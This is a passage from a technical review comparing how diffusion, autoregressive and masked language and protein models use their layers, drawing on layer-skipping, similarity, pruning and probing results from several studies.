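| 2 | 95% | 82% | 101% | 91% |
| 4 | 94% | 42% | 68% | 18% |
| 5 | 94% | 15% | 55% | 4% |
| 6 | 94% | 6% | 22% | 4% |

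The other benchmarks were MATH-500, a harder set of maths problems, and two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. With six layers skipped, average retention over the four benchmarks was 92% for LLaDA, 17% for the base version of Dream, 5% for Qwen and 4% for the instruction-tuned Dream.

Small differences in these results mean little, because scores sometimes rose when one more layer was skipped. LLaDA's GSM8K accuracy was 94% of its original level with six layers skipped and 104% with seven. On MBPP, the base version of Dream kept 48% of its original score with two layers skipped and 91% with three. The gap between LLaDA and Qwen with six layers skipped is far larger than this variation.

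Like LLaDA, Dream generates text by denoising and uses bidirectional attention, but it tolerates far less layer skipping. Denoising and bidirectional attention alone therefore can't explain LLaDA's tolerance.

### How much depends on the choice of layers

Goel and colleagues compared their rule with three others, but only in LLaDA:

| How they chose the layers | GSM8K, 6 skipped | GSM8K, 8 skipped | HumanEval, 6 skipped | HumanEval, 8 skipped |
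|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar, none adjacent | 94% | 94% | 83% | 60% |
| Most similar, adjacent allowed | 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |
| Evenly spaced | 87% | 71% | 55% | 30% |
| Random | 77% | 62% | 36% | 21% |

LLaDA kept 77% of its GSM8K accuracy with six random layers missing, while Qwen kept 6% when the rule was used to choose the layers. So the rule accounts for only a small part of LLaDA's advantage, at least on this benchmark.

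The result for adjacent layers shows that LLaDA needs its early layers as a group, even though each adds little by itself. The layers that change the residual stream least are concentrated in the first half of the network, so a rule that allows adjacent layers to be removed probably removes several in a row. Allowing this did no harm on GSM8K when six layers were removed, but with eight removed it cut retention from 94% to 40%.

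Qwen and Dream have no random control, so the rule may simply suit them badly. Chen and colleagues used a different score instead of cosine similarity alone, and the autoregressive LLaMA2-7B kept over 91% of its performance after losing a quarter of its layers. Their benchmarks were different, so this figure is not directly comparable with LLaDA's, but it shows that autoregressive models don't always collapse when they lose that many layers.

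### Other differences between LLaDA and Qwen

LLaDA has 32 layers and Qwen has 28, so skipping six removes 18.75% of LLaDA's layers and 21.4% of Qwen's. It is fairer to compare skipping six layers of LLaDA with skipping five of Qwen (17.9%). Qwen then keeps 12% to 18% of its accuracy on the four benchmarks, while LLaDA keeps 83% to 97%, so the unequal layer counts hardly affect the conclusion.

Qwen's starting accuracy is a more serious problem. Goel and colleagues measured 62% on GSM8K for the full model, but *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) lists 91.6% for the same model. For LLaDA and the instruction-tuned Dream, it lists 77.5% and 81.0%, close to the 79% and 80% that Goel and colleagues measured. Something in their experiment, perhaps the prompt, the sampling or the way of extracting answers, therefore lowered Qwen's score by about 30 points but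 barely affected the diffusion models' scores.

Retention is measured relative to each model's own starting accuracy, so a low baseline does not automatically bias it. But if Qwen was already losing points because its answers were in the wrong format, skipping layers might have caused more formatting errors rather than worse reasoning. Repeating the test with Qwen at its usual accuracy would settle this.

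The paper also gives two different averages for Qwen with two layers skipped: about 63% in the introduction and 85% in the results section. The four benchmark scores average 85%, which is higher than the 78% for the base version of Dream. Qwen therefore tolerates skipping two layers, but its accuracy falls sharply between two and five skipped layers.

The models differ most in how much training they had. Nie and colleagues list 2.3 trillion training tokens for LLaDA and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, plus 0.6 trillion for converting Qwen2.5 into Dream. The effect of skipping a layer can grow during training, so skipping might affect LLaDA less because it has had about an eighth of Qwen's training, and affect Dream more because it started from Qwen. Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to the diffusion objective, but the results from their three models fit either explanation.

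### Similar early layers and one dominant channel

In LLaDA, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers stays above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13 and is lowest in layers 24 to 31. Qwen and Dream have no such plateau, and their similarity profiles closely match.

Goel and colleagues also compared the activations of neighbouring tokens within each layer. In LLaDA, these were very similar up to about layer 15, with similarity above 0.9. In Qwen and Dream, they differed considerably at every depth. Goel and colleagues infer that LLaDA's early layers build a "global" representation of the whole text, while autoregressive training keeps representations local.

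*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* suggests a simpler explanation for part of this. In the first half of LLaDA's layers, one activation channel, number 3848, is up to five times as large as the next largest. It is large at every token position, whereas the large channels known from autoregressive models usually appear only at particular tokens or positions. Such a channel would inflate the similarity between tokens as well as between layers.

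Excluding the dominant channel from the calculation made LLaDA's layers less similar to one another, but they were still more similar than those of Llama 3.1 8B. The channel therefore explains only part of the similarity between layers. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between tokens with the channel excluded, so the evidence for a "global" representation is weaker than it looks from the raw values.

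LLaDA depends heavily on this channel. Removing it lowered the model's accuracy on a small subset of GSM8K from 83% to 0%, and the model repeated a single word regardless of the question. Removing the largest channel in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy from 83% to 79%.

The paper describes the channel both as a constant bias and as a carrier of information, but a constant value carries no information about the input. Replacing the channel with its average value would test which role the model relies on. If the model still worked, it would need only a large constant there, and if it failed, the small variations in the channel would matter.

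### The overtraining account

In large autoregressive models, late layers that are highly similar to each other are usually weakly trained. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* argues that LLaDA's early layers are instead similar because they are strongly trained. Its evidence is that the Hill exponent of the weights is much lower in LLaDA's early layers than in the rest of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, the exponent varies much less with depth.

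According to this explanation, the early layers train so strongly that a few directions dominate their weights. One channel grows until the model cannot work without it, while the other channels carry repetitive content. "Overtrained" here means trained too much relative to the model's other layers, not that LLaDA had too much training overall.

The account fits the measurements, but the order of events is a guess. The low exponents and the dominant channel occur in the same layers, which does not establish that one caused the other. If the account is right, the exponents should fall before or while the channel grows, which could be tested on checkpoints from LLaDA's training.

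The researchers also tested whether the early layers are easier to compress. They removed half of each model's weights in total but varied the share by layer. One schedule lowered the share steadily from 58% in the first layer to 42% in the last, and the other did the reverse. LLaDA scored 8.4% higher when the early layers lost more weights, while Llama scored 8.4% lower.

With 70% of the weights pruned, the best order was no longer reversed on question answering. LLaDA did better when the late layers lost more weights than the early ones. The researchers suspect that pruning this heavily starts to remove weights connected to the dominant channel.

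Storing each weight with only 3 bits also hurt LLaDA less than Llama: its GSM8K score fell by 1.8%, compared with 64.7% for Llama. These tests make every layer less precise instead of removing whole layers, so they are separate evidence that LLaDA is robust. Like the skipping tests, they can't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the two models also differ in other ways.

### What the 160-million-parameter twins show

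The small twin models avoid most of these differences. The researchers averaged the cosine similarities among the first four of their 12 layers and among the last four:

| Model | First four layers | Last four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.877 | 0.787 |
| Autoregressive | 0.818 | 0.829 |

The diffusion model's early layers are more similar to each other than its late layers are. Its autoregressive twin shows almost no such difference, so it has little of the late-layer redundancy found in larger autoregressive models.

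Each average covers 16 values, but four layers form only six pairs, so the 16 must include every pair twice and each layer's similarity with itself, which is always 1. Without the four self-similarities, the early averages become 0.836 and 0.757, and the late averages become 0.716 and 0.772. This makes the differences between the twins a third larger but doesn't change their direction.

The other results also partly match those of the larger models. The diffusion twin has lower Hill exponents in its early layers and loses less accuracy when compressed. It does best when pruning removes more weights from the early layers than from the later ones, while the autoregressive twin does best with fewer removed from the early layers once pruning exceeds 40%.

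The twins had equal amounts of training, so less training cannot explain why the diffusion model's early layers are more alike. This also makes it a less likely explanation for the similarity of LLaDA's early layers. It could still explain why LLaDA tolerates skipped layers, because the researchers did not test layer skipping in the twins.

The diffusion twin has no dominant channel, which the researchers expected because such outliers usually appear only in models with several billion parameters. Early similarity and low exponents can occur even without one, so the twins do not support the account's claim that the channel makes the layers alike.

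The summary for a 2026 conference says that the pair reproduces the pattern, "isolating the diffusion objective as the cause". This claim is too strong because the attention direction also changed. Without repeated runs, the difference of 0.06 could be due to chance.

*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides a second pair of small models that could help with replication. The two models have the same training data, number of layers, training steps and hardware, but the diffusion model has 31.6% more parameters, partly because of an extra module that takes the noise level as input. The comparison was not designed to study layers, but the same similarity and skipping tests would work on these models.

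### What changes when an autoregressive model is converted

If Dream's layers look like Qwen's, conversion to diffusion might seem to leave the use of depth alone. Kong and colleagues found that this depends on the task. The table gives the average layer of the strongest connections, weighted by contribution, before and after conversion:

| Task | Qwen → Dream | LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
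| Name who received a gift | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Give a later year | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Fill in a missing phrase | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The first two tasks depend mainly on earlier text, and the last two on the whole sequence. In Countdown, for example, the first number in an expression is right only if the rest of the expression can still reach the target. Work on whole-sequence tasks moved from the middle of the network to its early layers in both pairs of models. The shift went in the same direction whether Kong and colleagues kept 50 connections or 1,000.

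The connections themselves also changed. Of the 1,000 strongest connections in each model, Qwen and Dream shared about 320 in the gift task but only about 16 in Countdown. In the gift task, removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other connections left it at 92.4%.

For Countdown, Kong and colleagues set the outputs of selected attention heads and MLP dimensions in layers 2 to 8 to zero. The converted model's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 35.2%. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions, or components in layers 16 to 24, left accuracy at 89.4%.

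This is good evidence that the selected components are important for solving Countdown, but weaker evidence that conversion made them important. There is no matching test on Qwen, the original autoregressive model, which might also fail without its most important early components. The starting accuracy of 91.2% seems to come from an easier selection of problems, since Dream solves only 47.7% of the full set.

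Kong and colleagues also used the logit lens to measure how strongly individual components favour particular tokens. In Qwen, a few components strongly favoured one token, while in Dream many components each made a smaller contribution. They treated these results as a description of the components, not as proof of what each one does.

### Whether these findings conflict

The studies found early layers to be redundant in LLaDA but essential in converted models. Both results could be true, because LLaDA is a native diffusion model and Kong and colleagues did not study it.

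Both findings could even be true of the same model. Goel and colleagues removed the layers that change the residual stream least and avoided removing adjacent ones, whereas Kong and colleagues removed the most important components from seven adjacent layers at once. A network can tolerate the first kind of removal and fail under the second, and LLaDA does fail when it loses too many adjacent layers.

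The disagreement about Dream is more direct. Goel and colleagues conclude that it keeps the layer dynamics of its autoregressive starting point, while Kong and colleagues describe a real reorganisation. Their measurements are compatible, because cosine similarity reflects the largest components of the residual stream, averaged over all tokens. New connections used to solve an arithmetic puzzle could be too small to change it noticeably. The gift task also shows that the model can keep much of its old structure while using new connections for other tasks.

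Goel and colleagues' own skipping results suggest that Dream differs from Qwen in more than how it generates text. With five layers skipped, the base version of Dream kept 55% of its GSM8K accuracy, while Qwen kept 15%. But the instruction-tuned version of Dream kept only 4%, so the comparison depends on which version of Dream is used.

The shift toward early work in Countdown might also reflect Dream's masked positions rather than a new way of planning. When Qwen predicts a token of the solution, the earlier ones are already in its input. Dream starts with all 12 tokens masked, so its masked positions have to collect information that Qwen is given. The gift task is evidence against this as the full explanation, because its answer is also masked in Dream, but the work there moved slightly later.

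Removing the most important early components from Qwen as well as Dream would help, as would repeating the Countdown analysis on LLaDA. If LLaDA also does the work for Countdown in its early layers, its plateau contains a few essential components among layers that otherwise change little.

### Where the correctness of an answer becomes readable

Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, studied both depth and denoising steps. They trained linear probes on the activations of LLaDA and Dream to predict whether the finished answer would be correct. The tasks were writing short programs, solving GSM8K problems, answering science questions and producing structured JSON data. A program counted as correct if it passed all its tests.

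The researchers ran 128 denoising steps and probed every layer at seven of those steps. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.53 to 0.58 rather than 0.5 because the researchers kept the best layer each time.

For programs, the AUC was 0.76 in both diffusion models at the first step, when the whole answer was still masked. It later rose to 0.84 in LLaDA and 0.87 in Dream. A probe on Qwen's activations at the end of the prompt also reached 0.76 when predicting whether the diffusion models would succeed. The early signal therefore mostly reflects how hard the problem is.

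The later gain is harder to interpret. Chiu and Liu say that single-pass autoregressive decoding lacks it, but they probed Qwen only before it wrote an answer. An autoregressive model that has written half a program also has more information about whether the program will work. Probing Qwen partway through its answers would show whether the gain is specific to diffusion.

The best layers were mostly in the upper part of both networks, at layers 22 to 28 of 33 in LLaDA and 15 to 25 of 29 in Dream. In Qwen, they were at layers 18 to 27 of 28. This fits with LLaDA's early layers contributing less, but it does not distinguish LLaDA from Qwen, whose best layers are just as deep. On the programming tasks, LLaDA's best layer varied between 15 and 31 across steps. With only 257 problems, this variation may be noise.

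JSON was the exception, with Dream's best layers being 4 to 7 from step 32 on. Chiu and Liu suggest that conversion lets simple tasks use the lower layers. Kong and colleagues found something similar, but for demanding tasks. The probe may also be detecting answer length, which is very easy to read here (an AUC of 0.99). When correct and incorrect answers were matched for length, Dream's best AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.75.

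Zhou and colleagues found a clearer difference in timing when they tracked features for topic, sentiment and style during text generation. In Dream, these features increased only in the last quarter of the denoising steps, at every layer they examined. In the deepest LLaDA layer they examined, about 72% of the increase for sentiment came in the first eighth of the steps. They attribute Dream's late change to its autoregressive origin. Two models can thus use similar layers but develop these features at different times, and averaging over denoising steps would hide that difference.

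### Changing only the prediction target in image models

None of these text comparisons changes only the training target. *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for images. Image diffusion models receive a mixture of a clean image x and random noise ε. They can learn to predict the noise, the clean image or a combination such as ε − x, and any of these predictions is enough to generate images.

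Meng and colleagues trained models with the same architecture to predict different targets. They used each layer's activations to match points between pictures, such as the left ear of a cat in two photographs. Matching accuracy rose with depth and then fell. The rise began at a deeper layer in models that predicted a mixture of noise and image than in models that predicted mostly one or the other.

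They explain this by dividing the layers into three phases. The early layers extract information about the image and the noise and store it in the stream, the middle layers build an abstract description of the image, and the last layers combine both into the prediction. A mixed target needs more stored information, so the first phase takes more layers.

To test the first phase, they set the MLP updates in those layers to zero. The prediction loss rose from 0.385 to 0.418, but point matching improved. Judged by the probe alone, the layers looked harmful, even though they helped the model predict. Removing the same number of MLP updates from the middle phase raised the loss to 0.426 and made matching worse.

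The same caution applies to LLaDA's early plateau. Layers that barely improve a probe's accuracy or barely change the direction of the residual stream may be storing information that the model uses much later.

Matching accuracy also depended on how the loss weighted different noise levels. Its peak was much lower in a model that predicted noise and whose training emphasised very noisy images. That model's input was almost pure noise, so it could predict the noise well without representing the image's content. The first phase also shortened during training, which is another reason to compare models at the same stage.

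These results show that the prediction target and the loss weighting can change how a diffusion model uses its depth, even when its attention pattern stays the same. They do not show how diffusion differs from next-token prediction. Masked text has no equivalent of choosing whether to predict the noise or the image, so the nearest experiment in text would vary how heavily the loss weights each masking rate.

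### Newer native diffusion models

In June 2026, Nie and colleagues released iLLaDA, a second native diffusion language model of LLaDA-8B's size. They trained it from random weights on 12 trillion tokens. It has 32 layers of the same width as LLaDA's, uses bidirectional attention and the same diffusion loss, and has public weights.

Most other large diffusion models are less useful for this question. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) lists eight families, of which only LLaDA and Dream were trained with masking across the whole sequence. The others work in blocks of 4 to 32 tokens. LLaDA2.0, which has up to 100 billion parameters, also started from an autoregressive model. Protein research offers more native models, and *From Words to Amino Acids* finds depth inefficiency in protein models under all three objectives.

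No study appears to have examined iLLaDA's layers yet. iLLaDA has had about five times as much training as LLaDA, which makes it a good test of the main alternative explanation, that LLaDA tolerates skipped layers because its training was limited, although iLLaDA also shares keys and values between attention heads and uses one matrix for both its embeddings and its output head. If iLLaDA also keeps most of its accuracy with six layers skipped, limited training is unlikely to explain LLaDA's tolerance. If its accuracy collapses as Qwen's does, the diffusion objective is probably not the main reason.

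## Testing all three objectives in protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order largely determines how the protein folds and what it does. There are 20 standard amino acids, and a protein language model usually treats each one as a token. *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language* (Hart, Han et al., 2026) reports a vocabulary of slightly over 20 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Llama, and an average protein length of about 300 amino acids. Researchers train these models on millions of natural sequences, then use them to predict what a protein does, estimate the effects of mutations and design new proteins.

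Proteins are useful for comparing objectives because masked, diffusion and autoregressive protein models all exist in several public sizes. *From Words to Amino Acids* applies one set of tests to 26 of them, from seven families:

| Family | Objective | Sizes tested (parameters) | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | Masked | Six, 8 million to 15 billion | Sequence |
| ESM3 | Masked | One, 1.4 billion | Sequence, structure and function |
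| Profluent-E1 | Masked | Three, 150 to 600 million | Sequence, with related proteins as context |
| DPLM | Diffusion | Three, 150 million to 3 billion | Sequence |
| DPLM2 | Diffusion | Three, 150 million to 3 billion | Sequence and structure |
| ProGen2 | Autoregressive | Four, up to 6.4 billion | Sequence |
| ProGen3 | Autoregressive | Six, 112 million to 3 billion | Sequence |

The main tests give every model only the sequence, including models that can also take a structure.

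### Skipping layers

The researchers drew 40 random sequences from UniRef50, a large protein database, and skipped layers one at a time. They measured the effects at later positions in the ProGen models and at held-out masked positions in the others.

In most families, skipping an early layer had a strong effect on later layers and skipping a late one had a weak effect. This pattern begins to appear in ESM2 at 35 million parameters, is clear at 150 million, and keeps getting stronger as the model grows. At 15 billion, many layers in the second half can be skipped with little effect on the layers after them. DPLM and ProGen2 also show the pattern more clearly as they grow. DPLM2 and Profluent-E1 show it at every size, though Profluent-E1's influential layers are arranged differently.

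*Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 layers for the 35-million-parameter ESM2, 30 for the 150-million version and 36 for the 3-billion version. From the 150-million to the 3-billion version, the number of parameters grows 20-fold, but the number of layers grows by only a fifth. The stronger pattern in this range therefore probably has more to do with the models' width, or with how much they learned, than with their depth.

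Late layers score lower partly because fewer layers follow them, and the study has no random-noise control or untrained baseline to measure how much this lowers their scores. But this bias exists at every model size, so it does not easily explain why the contrast grows between ESM2 models with almost the same number of layers.

ProGen3 shows the same overall pattern as ProGen2, but the pattern does not get stronger with size. The researchers suggest that this may be because ProGen3 is sparse. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each token passes through only some of the available MLPs. But ProGen3 also has different training data from ProGen2. *IsoPLM* shows how to separate the effects of architecture and data. It trained protein models of three sizes with the same data and recipe, varying only the architecture, and found that the apparent benefits of mixture-of-experts designs shrank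 as the models grew. However, it measured task performance and representations, not the effect of skipping layers.

### A second weak region in the early layers

The five non-autoregressive families have two regions of weak effects, one among the early layers and one among the late layers. Linear CKA, which compares layers without skipping anything, also shows high similarity within both regions.

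The researchers suggest that the early layers refine features that have little effect on other positions at first but a strong effect at later stages. The output changes fit this idea: in DPLM, DPLM2 and Profluent-E1, skipping a deeper layer changes the output less, and ESM2 shows the same trend with some fluctuation. So in these families, the early layers matter for the prediction even though they hardly build on one another. Their position cannot explain these weak effects on one another, since early layers have the most layers after them.

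The autoregressive families lack the early region, but the training objective may not be the reason. Their skipping test was different, though that is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the difference also appears in CKA, which used no skipping. Attention direction is harder to rule out, because all five families with the early region use bidirectional attention and received partly masked inputs. The same is true of LLaDA, whose early layers are also unusually similar to one another.

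### Predictions read from each layer

For the tuned lens, the researchers trained an adapter for every layer on 435,458 other UniRef50 sequences. They then measured each layer's KL divergence from the final prediction and how often its top amino acid matched the final one.

In every family, the predictions of deeper layers were closer to the final one. In ProGen2, from the medium size upward, the divergence from the final prediction stayed fairly steady in the early layers and then gradually fell. The top amino acid often matched the final one well before the last layer, and the researchers conclude that late layers mainly adjust the model's confidence.

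The larger ESM2 models fit this conclusion less well, because their top-1 overlap rises most in the final layers. Late layers in these models apparently still change which amino acid ranks first. This is compatible with the skipping results, because those results exclude a layer's effect on its own position.

Early agreement also means less with such a small vocabulary. Random guessing among 20 amino acids would match the final prediction 5% of the time, and always choosing a common amino acid would do better. The divergence is also on a different scale, because a uniform guess can be at most ln 20, or 3.0, from the final distribution, compared with 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000. A low divergence in a protein model therefore does not show that its predictions settle earlier than a text model's.

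### ProteinGym scores by layer

ProteinGym is a benchmark of mutation effects. Its 217 assays come from *deep mutational scanning*, in which researchers make many variants of a protein and measure a property such as stability or activity. To score a mutation with a masked or diffusion model, they hide the position and compute

score = log p(mutant amino acid) − log p(original amino acid).

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 40% to the original amino acid, leucine, 20% to valine and 2% to proline. Changing leucine to valine scores −0.7 and changing it to proline scores −3.0, so the model ranks the change to proline as more harmful. A variant with several mutations gets the sum of their scores. Autoregressive models use a likelihood ratio instead. ProteinGym computes the rank correlation between the scores and the measurements in each assay, then averages the correlations across assays.

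*From Words to Amino Acids* repeats this after every layer:

| Models | How the score changes with depth |
|---|---|
| ESM2 below 650 million parameters | Improves fairly steadily |
| ESM2 from 650 million parameters | Strong by the middle layers, then improves slowly |
| DPLM and DPLM2 | Levels off slightly at 150 million parameters, more clearly in larger models |
| Profluent-E1 | Makes most of its gains before the last 40% of layers |
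| ProGen2, medium and larger | Changes little after about half the layers |
| ProGen3 | Improves more steadily, with a weaker late plateau |
| ESM3 | Nearly flat for the first 60% of layers, then rises |

The paper also reports that the first half of the layers adds little in ESM2 models of every size. If the larger models already perform well by the middle layers, they presumably make most of their gains in a fairly narrow range of layers around that point. Most measured properties follow the average curve, though stability levels off even more clearly.

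### Does the output head hide the early layers' work?

The ProteinGym scores for each layer come from the model's standard output head, which was trained on the last layer's activations. This method is a logit lens, and in GPT-2 Small it made the first half of the network look much less useful than the tuned lens did. It could also explain ESM2's slow start and ESM3's flat scores over the first 60% of its layers.

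Joeres and colleagues provide a partial check because they trained a new linear probe for every layer on the model's own training task. For ESM2, they masked 15% of the amino acids in 10,000 proteins and had the probes predict them. For ProGen2, they cut each protein at a random position and had the probes predict the next amino acid. In both families, the probes' loss fell almost steadily with depth.

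The early layers of ESM2 therefore make amino acids easier to predict, and their contribution is probably larger than the standard head shows. The check is partial because it did not include ESM3 and because better amino acid prediction does not guarantee a better ranking of mutations.

A poorly matched head is less likely to explain the late plateaus than the flat early scores, because the head should fit the late layers best. A better readout would mostly raise the early scores and make the curve level off sooner. ProGen2's plateau after half its depth is therefore more reliable than the flat early scores.

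But the probes' loss kept falling in the second half of ProGen2, so this plateau does not mean those layers do nothing. They may improve predictions in ways that do not help rank mutations. Scoring ProteinGym again with these models' existing tuned-lens adapters would show how much of each curve's shape comes from the head.

Joeres and colleagues also found that late layers help more with familiar proteins. They compared familiar proteins with 11,444 sequences that had less than 30% identity to any protein in UniProt, a major source of training data. The probes' losses were similar for both groups in the early layers, but fell much faster for the familiar proteins in the deeper layers. The 40 sequences in the skipping test came from UniRef50, on which ESM2 and DPLM were trained, so the test's results may not hold for unfamiliar proteins.

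### Why ESM3 differs

ESM3 uses its layers differently from the other families. Skipping a layer in the first half has little effect on later layers, and the layers near the middle influence the output most. ESM3 also has a weak late region, but its boundary is less sharp than in the other families.

The researchers suspected that ESM3 uses its early layers to bring sequence and structure into a common form. To test this, they gave it 50 proteins from the Protein Data Bank, first as sequences only and then as structures only. They computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations for every pair of layers. The similarity was high across the first 60% of the layers, then dropped sharply except between layers at similar depths. The ProteinGym score also starts to rise at roughly the depth where the similarity drops.

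The match in depth supports their explanation but does not establish it. One large activation channel with a nearly constant value could also make the similarity high for most pairs of early layers. A simple control would compare the sequence activations of one protein with the structure activations of another. If the similarity stayed just as high, the original result would not show that ESM3 aligns its representations of a protein's sequence and structure.

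DPLM2 also accepts sequence and structure, but its similarity is more even across depth and it has no comparable transition. Handling two kinds of input is therefore not enough to produce ESM3's pattern. DPLM2 uses one output head for both, while ESM3 has separate heads.

At least one early component of ESM3 is important. *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* (2026) reports that structural information enters the network through a single attention head in the first layer. Removing that head changed the predicted secondary structure (the local folding pattern, such as a helix or strand) at 40% of amino acids, while removing random heads from the same layer changed it at fewer than 17%. In the skipping test, the early region was still weak when ESM3 received structures, so the first layer may be an exception, or it may mostly affect predictions at the same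 position.

### What trained probes find

Joeres and colleagues also trained probes for 15 biological tasks on every layer of 13 models, nine masked and four autoregressive. The last layer was best in 21% of the 186 model-task combinations with linear probes, and in 16% with *nearest-neighbour probes*, which predict from the ten most similar training examples.

These percentages make the last layer look worse than it is. If all 33 layers of a model were equally good and only chance separated them, the last would score best about 3% of the time. The gap between the last layer's score and the best layer's is more informative, and it varies greatly between tasks. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 means the predictions are unrelated to the true values.

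| Model and task | Linear, best layer | Linear, last layer | Neighbour, best layer | Neighbour, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2 650M, whether a mutant fluoresces | 0.815 | 0.435 | 0.621 | 0.511 |
| ESM2 650M, stability of mostly designed proteins | 0.747 | −0.168 | 0.747 | 0.684 |
| ESM2 650M, stability of mutated natural proteins | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.911 | 0.906 |
| ESM2 650M, overall fold | 0.851 | 0.778 | 0.834 | 0.560 |
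| ESM2 650M, secondary structure | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| ProGen2 medium, overall fold | 0.761 | 0.719 | 0.729 | 0.435 |
| ProGen2 medium, secondary structure | 0.588 | 0.567 | 0.555 | 0.386 |

The score of −0.168 is probably a failure of the linear probe, because the nearest-neighbour probe still scores 0.684 on the same activations.

Joeres and colleagues conclude that the best layer depends on how closely a task resembles the training objective. Secondary structure, like the training task, concerns individual amino acids, and it is generally easier to predict from deeper layers. Properties of whole proteins are usually easiest to predict from earlier layers. Stability, in the third row of the table, is an exception because it is a property of the whole protein but can be predicted from the last layer as well as from any other.

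Fine-tuning supports their conclusion. They fine-tuned the 150-million-parameter ESM2 on six tasks. Probe performance on those tasks then generally rose through to the last layer, while the layers became worse at predicting masked amino acids. Before fine-tuning, the late layers had probably been specialised for the original training task rather than unused.

Hart and colleagues made practical use of the strong intermediate layers in three masked protein models. They attached a small classifier to every layer and stopped the computation at the first layer whose classifier was confident enough. This improved accuracy by 0.4 to 7.01 percentage points on tasks that did not involve structure and reduced computation by more than 10%. In text models, simple early exits usually save time but reduce accuracy.

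The ProteinGym curves and the probe results differ but are compatible. Joeres and colleagues explain that ProteinGym scoring uses the training objective, while a trained probe can use local sequence patterns already present in early layers. The depth at which mutation effects become readable therefore depends on the readout method as well as the model.

The probes show no consistent difference between objectives. Joeres and colleagues report that most of their autoregressive models, except ProGen2 large, lose less performance in the deepest layers than the masked ones. In the table, ProGen2 medium loses less than ESM2 only on overall fold with a linear probe. It loses slightly more on fold with the nearest-neighbour probe, and more on secondary structure with either probe.

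### The diffusion models began as masked models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Diffusion Language Models Are Versatile Protein Learners* that the loss often spiked when they trained DPLM from random weights with the diffusion loss. They suspected that filling in almost fully masked proteins was too hard for an untrained model. They therefore started from a masked model, either their own or the published ESM2, and continued training with the diffusion loss. DPLM has the same architecture as ESM2.

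DPLM2 started from DPLM, so the weights of all six diffusion models in *From Words to Amino Acids* trace back to masked training. Their resemblance to ESM2 may be inherited, like the resemblance between Dream's layers and Qwen's. The results show that the pattern is present after diffusion training, but not that diffusion training would produce it from random weights.

Researchers do not always agree on whether a model's training objective is masked or diffusion. Kuleshov and colleagues classify ESM3 as a masked diffusion model, while *From Words to Amino Acids* classifies it as masked.

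If Kuleshov and colleagues are right, ESM3 may be the only diffusion model in the study that did not start from a masked model. It also has the weakest early layers of any family, similar to the redundant early layers of LLaDA. The similarity could be a coincidence, since ESM3 also differs from the other families in its inputs. Still, it is a reason to test a native diffusion model trained only on protein sequences.

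Wang and colleagues made such a model. They stabilised training from random weights by limiting the size of the gradients, trained for 300,000 steps instead of 100,000, and reached comparable performance. Comparing its layers with those of ESM2 would be especially informative because both models use bidirectional attention and the same architecture. Attention direction therefore couldn't explain a difference between them, although the amount of training could.

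Wang and colleagues also trained an autoregressive model with DPLM's architecture but causal attention. Running the skipping tests on all three models would give a much better comparison of the objectives than testing seven families with different designs.

### The same pattern does not mean the same computation

*From Words to Amino Acids* shows that depth inefficiency can occur under each objective. It does not compare families with one another, so the objective could still affect how strong the inefficiency is or where it occurs.

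An earlier version of *From Words to Amino Acids*, which covered six models, reported that in all of them later layers depend less on earlier computations and mainly refine the output. The current version makes the broader claim that a subset of layers performs most of the useful computation. This wording accommodates ESM3 but makes the finding less specific, because weak early layers and weak late layers now both count as depth inefficiency.

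Models with similar skipping patterns can still represent different things at the same depth. The 2026 conference paper *Structural Locality Differentiates Residue-Tokenised Bidirectional and Causal Protein Language Model Families* compares ESM2 with RITA, a causal protein model, at nine matched relative depths. It uses *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few learned features. At every depth, ESM2's features had stronger *structural locality*, meaning they were more closely tied to amino acids that are near each other in the folded protein. The difference remained when the researchers tested other proteins and when they retrained the autoencoders.

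Attention direction could explain this even if the loss has no effect. Two amino acids far apart in the chain can touch in the folded protein, but a causal model processes the first without access to the second, whereas ESM2 can use both at either position.

The same study examined ProtT5, which has a bidirectional encoder and an autoregressive decoder. One part had higher structural locality up to about 42% of their depth, and the other had higher locality after that. A comparison at a single depth could therefore have favoured either part.

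## Judging what depth usage says about capability

Depth usage describes where in the network a model computes, but it is not a reliable guide to what the model can do, which benchmarks measure. Recent experiments show that a model can need layers it can run without, that both weak and strong models can tolerate skipped layers, that late layers can be useful even if they only adjust predictions, and that making those layers do more does not always improve the model.

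### Layers that only some tasks need

The argument for removing layers relies mostly on results from multiple-choice tests. In 2024, Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its MMLU score, but Csordás and colleagues note that this did not hold for maths.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, found a similar contrast in Qwen3-8B. As they removed more layers, MMLU accuracy fell gradually, but accuracy on AIME24 competition problems was near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. They also varied how long the model could reason before answering, from 512 to 8,192 tokens. The intact model improved with more reasoning, but the model barely improved when two or three layers were missing.

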